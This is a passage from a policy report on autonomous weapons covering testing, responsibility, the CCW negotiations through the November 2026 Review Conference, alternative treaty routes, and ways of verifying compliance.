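Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, and the directive calls for automated testing tools whenever feasible. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) objects that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and could not reliably test more complex ones. This probably goes too far, because simulation can reveal many faults in complex software. But it is much weaker as proof that no faults remain, because engineers can only simulate the farm truck if they think of it, and an enemy will look for tricks they missed.

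Retraining creates another problem because the software's clean record comes from the old version. The directive requires testing to ensure that changes haven't degraded critical safety features. Testers can easily rerun the old cases, but if engineers have trained the software on them, a good score shows little about how it will handle new ones. Testers should therefore keep some vehicles and places hidden from the engineers, so that the software can't be trained on them.

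The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and leaves officials to set the thresholds. Without a maximum rate for each weapon and its intended surroundings, nobody can tell whether 300 trials are enough. A single rate for every weapon would make little sense, since few civilians are near a gun used at sea, for example.

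### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Testing can make mistakes rarer but can't rule them out. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of these mistakes, and that using such weapons would therefore be unethical. His argument has four premises:

1. To fight a war justly, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for wrongful deaths.
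2. The makers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible if they warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong targets, and its later choices are beyond their control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the commander's orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

Hardly anyone disputes the fourth premise for existing machines, but the first is less secure. If a well-made shell has a hidden defect and lands on a house, perhaps nobody deserves blame, yet few people conclude that using artillery is always unjust. Sparrow could answer that an autonomous weapon chooses, while a defective shell doesn't. But that answer depends on a stronger kind of choice than current weapons make, since a Harpy that matches a signal with its library has no reasons of its own.

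The second premise excuses only makers who were honest and careful. A company that hid a known fault, or never tested its system in the conditions it advertised, would be responsible for that.

The main dispute is about the third premise. The usual reply is that commanders answer for their decision to use the weapon, operators for how they use it, and states for what their armed forces do. An officer who launches a drone over a farming district, knowing that engineers tested it only in the desert, has taken an unjustified risk with other people's lives, even if the officer couldn't predict which truck the drone would hit. Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that armies could assign responsibility to the commander, but thought this would become less fair as machines became more autonomous.

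An army could use the commander as a convenient person to blame. If officials told an officer that a drone was safe to use in farming country and their test report was false, those officials should take most of the blame. Blaming the officer is fair only if their training covered the weapon's known weaknesses. The directive requires the services to certify operators' training and review it periodically.

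Autonomous weapons leave a larger gap in criminal responsibility than in moral responsibility. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness sometimes suffices, so an honest mistake may not be a crime. Command responsibility doesn't close this gap, because it applies to commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a machine can't commit a crime. But the same gap exists with ordinary weapons. A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. This may help the victims, but it won't necessarily make officers more careful.

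Just Security describes a case in which aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the swarm searches for individual tanks and makes an unlawful attack, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. A commander who could have told the swarm to turn back if the formation dispersed, but didn't, should bear much of the blame. If the commander gave that instruction and the software failed to follow it, investigators should look at the engineers and testers instead.

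The reply to Sparrow works reasonably well for today's weapons, but it would work less well for a machine that formed its own plans from a general order. In either case, somebody has to be able to find out what happened.

### Logs, investigations and incident reports

The records an investigator needs depend on whose conduct is in question.

| Who might answer for an error | What they might have done wrong | Records needed |
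|---|---|---|
| Commander | Launched in unsuitable conditions or set the limits too wide | The orders, target profile, area, time limit and intelligence |
| Operator | Failed to stop an attack that was clearly going wrong | Timed sensor images, alerts and commands |
| Engineers and testers | Hid a fault or carelessly missed it | The software version, training data, test results and list of known faults |
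| Approving officials | Waived or rushed a review without good reason | The review, any waiver and the reasons given |
| State | Its forces carried out an unlawful attack | Evidence of whose weapon it was and what it hit |

A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its own memory, so the unit that launches it should keep a copy of its settings. That copy won't include the camera's images from the flight, which the drone could send back only if it had a working radio link. Engineers could add a recorder that survives the explosion, but an enemy might find it first. If the army encrypts the recorder to keep the enemy from reading it, independent investigators will also need the key.

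Some of the software records should already exist in the United States. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, Pentagon software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. People must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety. The records would help an investigator trace the source of a fault, but they wouldn't show what a weapon detected during an attack.

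The First Additional Protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. American rules also require units to report possible violations of the law of war. Neither duty clearly covers a near miss, such as a drone that locks onto an ambulance but runs out of fuel before it can strike. Aviation safety depends heavily on reports of near misses, and the case for collecting them is at least as strong for weapons, because they reveal faults before anybody dies. The two fatal Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 happened ten days apart. The faults weren't identical, so a quick warning after the first might not have saved the second pilot, but it would have given other crews a reason to distrust their screens.

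Soldiers will report fewer mistakes if they expect each report to end a career. Armed forces could encourage reporting by separating safety reports from criminal investigations, as many air forces do after crashes, while still prosecuting people who conceal evidence or act recklessly. Safety findings also need to reach people outside the unit. The Pentagon's unpublished report on Minab, for example, may contain lessons that other armies and software companies need.

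### Reviews, testing and accountability in the agreed elements

Paragraph 37 of the GGE's September 2026 report covers legal reviews and uses the word "must". Under Türkiye's narrow reading of "must", the paragraph creates no new duty to review weapons for a state that is outside the Protocol and denies having such a duty under customary law.

The draft that states were considering in March 2026 also called for realistic simulations, an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in its context of use, and steps against algorithmic and automation bias. It described these measures as additional to states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete that description so that the measures could become legal rules themselves. Legal status would make them harder to ignore, but "adequate understanding" would still need a standard, such as a minimum number of trials in the places where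 an army expects to fight.

Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the same draft's statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, along with measures to help users understand how their weapons work. The CCW's members had already accepted the principle on responsibility by consensus in 2019. It rules out blaming the machine but doesn't identify the person who should be held responsible. The reference to traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, would have helped identify that person, but states removed it from the final text, as Brazil complained.

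## The international talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW's members decide by consensus, which explains much of what has happened since the talks began in 2014. Brazil regretted that the September 2026 report dropped traceability, but it could not call a vote to keep it in. The consensus rule also helps explain why the Review Conference of November 2026 agreed to write an instrument without saying whether it would be legally binding.

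### How the consensus rule works

Consensus in the CCW means that no state formally objects when the chair proposes a decision. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it. *What can be done to support meaningful and inclusive disarmament outcomes* (2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that diplomats in disarmament talks often treat consensus as the default even where the rules allow a vote.

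The rule favours states that want no new law because the result of failure is no new law. Suppose governments rate possible treaties from 0, no new rules, to 10, a very strict ban, and each accepts any text that is closer to its own preference than 0 is. A government whose ideal treaty is a 2 will accept anything below 4. If all the others want a 9, they can still get only a little under 4 by consensus, whereas a majority vote would give them the 9. If one government's ideal is 0, it will accept nothing at all. (The numbers are invented.)

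Austria has the same veto as Russia, but blocking a weak text would leave it with no text, which it considers worse. The veto would be more useful to Austria if the failure of the Geneva talks led to a strict treaty elsewhere.

States have reason to block a CCW protocol even though it would bind only those that join it. Russia could let other states adopt a protocol and stay out, but the protocol would still give governments and courts a standard for judging Russian weapons, and it could make those weapons harder to sell. India's worry about stigma is consistent with this reasoning, and other states presumably have similar reasons, though they rarely give them.

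States can also use the rule to obstruct the procedure itself. The CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The president had accepted the job on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and delegations skipped the general debate.

The argument for consensus is that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the CCW. UNODA says that many people see decisions by consensus as more legitimate and universal. A limit that Russia, China and the United States had all accepted would also be worth more than the same limit without them. The CCW has produced such limits before, including the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, but it has not adopted a new protocol since the one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty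 talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, calls this legislative paralysis.

### From 2014 to the mandate of 2023

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

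States struggled to agree on anything more specific. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes an earlier session at which the two governments objected to calling human control and autonomy critical issues. Russia also objected to having the group develop parts of a framework of rules. At the Review Conference of December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but they got another year of talks, with instructions to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

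In November 2023, the members gave the group a more specific mandate. It was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures, and report to the Review Conference at the end of 2026. Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch statement to consultations in New York, calls this wording a carefully crafted formula. An "instrument" can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so a government that wanted a ban and one that wanted voluntary advice could both accept the mandate.

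### The rolling text

In den Bosch, who chaired the group for all three years, wrote a single draft, the rolling text, based on what states had proposed at the first session of 2024, and kept revising it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and two revisions of the first part on consecutive days in September 2025. The group met formally for ten days a year, and In den Bosch held many informal consultations in between.

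A shared draft made the talks more concrete because delegates had to say which words they objected to instead of repeating general positions. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states had said in a joint statement by September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

But at the top of the draft, GGE on LAWS described the wording as provisional, since "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This rule is common in negotiations, and it protects a government that accepts one paragraph in return for another. It also lets a state accept a paragraph for two years and then demand its removal in the last week, when everyone else has the most to lose from a breakdown. Austria complained that this had happened.

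In den Bosch had seen the danger and, at an online consultation in January 2026, urged delegations not to bring new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

### The deletions of September 2026

The last session was due to end on Friday 4 September. That afternoon In den Bosch suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a conference run past its deadline. Human Rights Watch reports that the group finished in the early hours of 5 September, although the group's report is officially dated the 4th.

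Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support, but it doesn't say which of the two asked for which change. The deletions are well documented, because several governments listed them publicly the following week.

The final text no longer refers to the design and development of autonomous weapons. It therefore mainly covers their use, and a government could argue that it doesn't apply to weapons still being designed or built. For a drone without an antenna, engineers decide at that stage whether anyone will be able to stop it.

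The group also narrowed the text's legal references from international law in general to international humanitarian law. The paragraph on control and human judgment seems to be a partial exception. In den Bosch and Brazil both said it requires compliance with the "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat broader than international humanitarian law.

The reference to ethical considerations went too, and with it the one place where the argument from dignity had a foothold.

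The fourth group of deletions removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Explainability means that people can find out why a system produced a particular result. Brazil told the United Nations preparatory meeting that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version of the draft. That can't be quite right, because some participants in the January consultation had already complained that agreed language on these subjects was missing. The text seems to have lost some of this language months before the final week and the rest during it.

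Most supporters of a treaty still accepted the report. Cuba called it weakened but sufficient as a basis for further work, and Human Rights Watch agreed. Germany's delegate said that, on reflection, he thought it an excellent result given how many ways the process could have gone wrong. Rejecting it would have left treaty supporters with only the 2019 guiding principles and given an easy argument to anyone who wanted to end the talks.

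According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument, or the basis for one. That position would matter more in November than the deletion of any adjective.

### The positions before the Review Conference

By September 2026, 76 states had said they supported moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55% of its 128 members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough to open negotiations.

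The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and that it decide by consensus how the group should continue. At the preparatory meeting a week later, the disagreement was mostly about the second recommendation. Mexico said it was time to move from deliberation to negotiation, and Austria said another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. Panama doubted that the group was worth keeping without a negotiating mandate, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days a year if the mandate stayed the same.

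Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". India wanted it to have enough time to continue deliberating. The United States asked for several years, more sessions and subgroups of specialists on legal and technical questions. These requests are reasonable, because questions such as when a software update needs a new legal review are difficult. They would also postpone any decision on a treaty, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a government wants to resolve the questions or delay the decision.

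France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would look for one that everybody could support. Several supporters of a treaty made a similar concession, apparently without realizing it. South Africa, for example, demanded a clear negotiating mandate but warned in the same speech against moving the subject out of the CCW. A government that rules out other forums gives up most of its leverage over the states blocking negotiations.

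### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes better reflect what most governments want. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
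| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Completion of the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | Negotiations in the CCW on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

These are committee votes. The full UN General Assembly votes again later, and it adopted the first three resolutions with 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour. In the third, resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the CCW's members to finish the elements.

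Support has stayed roughly constant even though the request has become more demanding. The main change is the American position. Løvold reports that the United States voted against the resolution on 29 October 2026, together with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China abstained.

The figure of 163 may still overstate support for a treaty. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", the same flexible word as in the 2023 mandate, so a government that wanted only guidelines could vote for it. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower count, from the middle of the Review Conference, of states that support binding law. That count is probably the better measure of support for a treaty, although it comes from a campaign that wants one. None of these resolutions obliges the CCW to do anything.

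### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador. Three proposals for the group's next mandate were already under consideration.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal, a year of negotiations on a new protocol. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of discussing them again beforehand. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new weapons, proposed a slower version, with a draft protocol by 2028.

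On 4 November, the United States instead proposed a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that states could revise such a text as technology and tactics change, and could apply it immediately without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also said that nobody had shown that autonomous weapons need new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly. The point about speed is a good one, since treaties often take years to enter into force. But states could also abandon a non-binding text easily, and avoiding ratification matters less when the timetable is already five years long.

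*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the proposals with the final document that the UN's disarmament office posted as the adopted version.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the members' meeting of 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft to the members' meeting of 2028 | 15 a year |
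| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the members' meeting of 2028 | 10 a year |

The result has Schialer's deadline and the American number of days. On bindingness it follows nobody.

Under the decision, the group has to write by consensus an instrument that sets out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. It must consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs to be codified and developed. Its report must also recommend the instrument's legal status and form, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the elements agreed in September. The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September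 2027, at an estimated total cost of $348,700.

The mandate does not include the word "negotiate". According to Yeni Safak, Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word. English-language reports give the replacement as "develop" or "elaborate". Campaigners quoted by WFTV blamed Russia for most of the obstruction that week, which fits Russia's public position, but the final document does not list who objected.

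The rest of the conference went badly. States never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, and they couldn't agree on part of the final declaration. The usual purpose of a review conference is to review how well governments have been following the CCW's existing protocols, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, but because of these failures states held no formal review.

### Whether the outcome was progress

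Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement when it came in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, but conceded that the glass was either half full or half empty. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said in A News that the path to a treaty was "still open; it's not closed".

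The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity by failing to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, though it saw the number of states that had wanted one as a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots said the agreed mandate was watered down. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, said it delayed dealing with the problem for two more years.

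The optimists have a point that the group's task has changed. From 2024 to 2026 the group had to list the possible contents of an instrument, and now it has to write the instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports Nakamitsu's view that this will require intensive negotiations, even though the mandate doesn't use the term. The omission is a symbolic loss, but she is probably right, because forty delegations arguing over the wording of a draft are in practice negotiating.

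The mandate does not specify an outcome for the talks. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject such a mandate as a waste of resources. Thöni said that the text might be binding, non-binding or a mixture, and that states would decide at the end. Until then, they will be drafting it without knowing whether it will be binding. A government is likely to accept "states must limit the area of operation" more readily in a guideline than in a treaty, so cautious governments will treat every sentence as if it might become law. Ambitious ones may weaken the text to make it acceptable as a treaty and still get only guidelines in 2028.

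The group must adopt its report by consensus, and the report includes the recommendation on the instrument's legal status. A state could therefore agree to every paragraph of the instrument and still block a recommendation that it be binding. The members' meeting that receives the report in 2028 also works by consensus, so a state could object there too.

The word "elaborate" isn't a reliable sign of progress either, because it was already in the 2021 mandate. If the March 2027 session opens with another debate about what human control means, the pessimists will have been right, but there will be more reason for hope if it opens with a draft that has operative paragraphs and brackets around the word "shall".

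### The summits and the American declaration

Some governments have tried to make progress through non-binding commitments. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

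The United States used the first summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The revised version of November 2023 commits governments to measures such as legal reviews, training for users, testing throughout a system's life, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revision dropped an earlier statement that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By November 2024, the date of the last widely cited count, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United States, most NATO members, Japan and South Korea. Russia, China and India had not.

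Both efforts cover more than the Geneva talks do. The declaration applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it covers Maven, which falls outside the GGE's definition. A separate General Assembly resolution, 79/239, also deals with military AI in general. It passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2.

American officials hoped that voluntary promises might gradually create a norm by attracting more states each year. Fewer states signed at A Coruña than at Seoul, which suggests that even voluntary promises are losing support, though the documents differed and some governments may have objected only to particular passages. The American declaration also has no procedure for dealing with a state that breaks its promises. After Minab, other endorsing governments could have asked the United States how its software and vetting matched the commitments it had written, but the declaration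 didn't require an answer.

### The landmine and cluster-munition treaties

Treaty supporters could also leave the CCW, as they have done twice before.

In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their protocol on mines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, which people set off by stepping on them. That October, Canada hosted a conference of governments that wanted to go further. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting everyone back to Ottawa to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated the treaty in Oslo that September, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

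Talks on cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, followed the same course ten years later. States at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2006 did not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway called a meeting in Oslo in February 2007, where 46 states committed to a ban, and 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008.

Each treaty took less than a year and a half from the first meeting to a finished text, while the CCW has been discussing autonomous weapons for more than twelve years. Both treaties are stricter than anything consensus could have produced, because they ban the weapons they cover instead of regulating their use. But the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither.

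Defenders of these treaties usually argue that they stigmatised the weapons even for countries that stayed out, and there is some evidence for this. After 1991 the United States almost stopped using anti-personnel mines, although it had not joined the ban. But the stigma was weaker than campaigners had hoped once a large war began in Europe. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states then left the mine treaty because they feared a Russian invasion, and Lithuania also left the cluster-munition treaty.

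An autonomous-weapons treaty without the main military powers would probably be even weaker than the landmine ban. By the 1990s, mines had been killing and maiming farmers and children for decades, doctors had documented the injuries, and many generals thought they could manage without mines. Autonomous weapons have few documented victims so far, and their military value is rising. Checking whether states comply would also be much harder, since a banned drone can look exactly like a permitted one.

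日本時事新聞 raises the objection that if North Korea, Russia and China stay out, a treaty would bind Japan while leaving the weapons of these dangerous neighbours unregulated. A ban limited to weapons that target people would disadvantage Japan much less than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

Being able to move negotiations out of the CCW matters even to states that would rather keep them there. After 2008, the United States and other large users of cluster munitions supported a weaker protocol inside the CCW. In 2011 about fifty states, most of them already committed to the stricter 2008 treaty, refused to accept it. They could block the protocol because they would still have the stricter treaty if the Geneva talks failed. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have no such alternative, and as long as South Africa and others insist on the CCW, a threat to leave is not very credible.

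### Using a majority vote

States could leave the CCW without starting again with a small group of friendly governments. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members have a conference called to consider an additional protocol. A majority is 65 states, and 70 members had already declared their support for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also told governments before the November conference that they would have a procedural option if consensus failed.

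However, the same article requires such a conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. A majority could almost certainly call the conference, but nobody has tested the legal argument that it could adopt a protocol there if Russia and the United States objected.

The General Assembly has a clearer procedure. In 2012 and 2013, states negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for exporting conventional weapons, at UN conferences that required consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013. A few days later, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

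This would suit autonomous weapons better than the landmine route in one respect, because the major powers would help to write the text before anyone voted on it. If the GGE produced a reasonable draft in 2028 and one or two states blocked it, the others could take it to New York. But the blocking states know this too, and could use the two years to weaken the draft until it was no longer worth taking there. Supporters would then have to reopen the text, losing much of the advantage of a draft that everybody had already worked on.

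Voting for a treaty doesn't oblige a state to join it. The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and signed it but never ratified it. Russia abstained and has not joined. China also abstained, but it joined in 2020.

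## Checking whether states comply

If states adopt a binding instrument, each member will want to know whether the others are obeying it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. A state can do some of this alone, with satellites and spies, but the rest requires the other side's cooperation, such as access to bases or records.

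Transparency means making information available, whether or not anyone can check it. A government that publishes its policy on autonomous weapons is being transparent, but readers can't tell from the policy what the government's drones do. Fujimoto and Benz explain that confidence-building measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The American suggestion that states voluntarily tell each other how they implement their obligations is one such measure.

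Verification has usually relied on physical differences between banned and permitted weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI.

### Why drones are harder to check than missiles

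A drone with a camera, a radio link, a small computer and a bomb can attack a vehicle its pilot picked or pick the vehicle itself, depending on its software. An inspector looking at the drone would see no difference. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that converting such a drone could be as simple as throwing a "(software) switch".

Inspecting a weapon's code would help only briefly because, as Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible*, armed forces could quickly upload a different version afterwards. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. Altmann also expects armed forces to reject such an inspection as far too intrusive. Inspections create a security risk too, because details that show who controls a weapon may also show an enemy how to jam it.

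The definition in paragraph 25 makes compliance harder to check, because it covers any weapon that "is capable of" choosing its own targets. To show that a drone falls outside the definition, a government would have to prove that no autonomous mode exists anywhere in its software, which Gubrud and Altmann consider virtually impossible. It is easier to check what a weapon did in a particular attack.

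Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and expect it to be only "limited" after five years of serious effort. States cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but Harack and colleagues think they could within the same five years.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards. They had in mind a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely operated ones, so a state would have to show that a person ordered each attack. Altmann's later version works roughly as follows:

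1. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A computer turns this record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to inspection, stores the hash with the time and sends both to a second glass box on the weapon.
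4. The weapon separately records when it fires, and its glass box stores a hash of that record too.
5. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the armed force keeps the records.
6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks and checks them against the hashes.

Suppose a drone destroys a truck in May and the organisation asks about it in November. If somebody edited the video in June, its hash will no longer match the original. The timestamps must show that the command came before the shot, and the code stored on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with the control station.

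The organisation could check attacks chosen at random or those where something looked suspicious. As with software trials, if 1% of a state's recorded attacks had no valid human command, a random sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them.

The hash proves only that nobody changed the record later. An army could still fake human decisions by filming somebody pressing a button every time the software picked a target. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to systematically study how states could cheat. The records would also count a target approved after a few seconds' glance as a human decision, although inspectors could at least see how long the person took and what was on the screen.

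Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is plausible for large drones, whose attacks armed forces already record, but less obvious for cheap ones, since *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Ukraine and Russia have built and fielded more than a million drones. Many of these destroy themselves when they attack. Altmann would have such a drone send its data to the control station just before impact, but it can't do this if an enemy has jammed the link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons.

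The scheme also fits a total ban better than the two-tier approach, which would leave many autonomous weapons legal within limits. But it could be adapted by having a glass box store a hash of the search area, time limit and target profile before launch. If the drone hit a bus outside the area, the army could not later claim that the area had included it. This would work even if the drone were jammed, because it needs no radio contact during the flight.

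### Declarations, observers and wreckage

Sealed records don't cover attacks by weapons that a state never registered. Gubrud and Altmann therefore also want states to declare their existing autonomous weapons and accept inspections. They argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide.

Altmann would also have states exchange photographs and sizes of their remotely operated weapons, and allow visits to bases and military exercises. His models are the now defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, under which European states still exchange military information. Observers at an exercise could look for drones that react faster than a person could, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Kallenborn would look for similar signs in combat, but warns that drones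 following pre-programmed GPS routes can look like a swarm. Drones that adapt together to unexpected events are better evidence.

Gubrud and Altmann claim in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that records, inspections and national intelligence would together make cheating not worth the risk. This seems too optimistic. A swarm designed to destroy an enemy's air defences probably needs large tests, but Kallenborn notes that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home. A country at war can also test its software in battle, with no foreign observer present with the operators.

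Wreckage can reveal some of what a state leaves out of its declarations. Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomous action if a drone could not receive commands, as with the drone in Zaporizhzhia that had no antenna. The lack of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence against autonomy, but finding one proves little. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

A treaty could make the investigators' work easier by requiring a registered glass box on every armed drone. A drone without one would then violate the treaty, whatever its software had done. Investigators who found a wreck would still have to show whose drone it was, and the explosion might have destroyed its glass box.

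### Limits on what an inspector can see

States could avoid the software problem by limiting features that inspectors can see or measure, such as the number of drones, their range or the weight they carry. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and he doesn't expect them to give these up.

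Inspectors could check a cap on weapons' numbers or physical capabilities more easily than a ban. A drone whose battery lasts ten minutes cannot search a district for six hours, whatever software it runs. Somebody could fit a larger battery, but refitting ten thousand drones would take longer and leave more evidence than updating their software. However, the cap would restrict piloted drones just as much. A cap on numbers would also be hard to enforce for small drones made from commercial parts, so physical limits make more sense for large, long-range weapons.

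Harack and colleagues consider limits on the computer inside the weapon. A state might show that a drone's processor, memory or power supply is too weak for full autonomy, or that its AI has no way to fire the weapon. An army could get around this by having a more powerful computer elsewhere send the command to fire. But the drone would then depend on a radio link, so the rule would still reduce its autonomy.

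A limit strict enough to prevent autonomous attacks might also prevent useful functions. For example, a module like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone can help a piloted drone keep tracking the vehicle its pilot selected.

### Limits on computing power

Proposals to verify rules on general-purpose AI usually start with the chips used to train it. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and check them for tampering. Other measures would verify that nobody was using the chips for large-scale training. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that substantial preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, especially for AI whose development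 needs thousands of highly specialised chips.

The software in a drone needs relatively little computing power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models have. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as the H200, a high-end data-centre chip.

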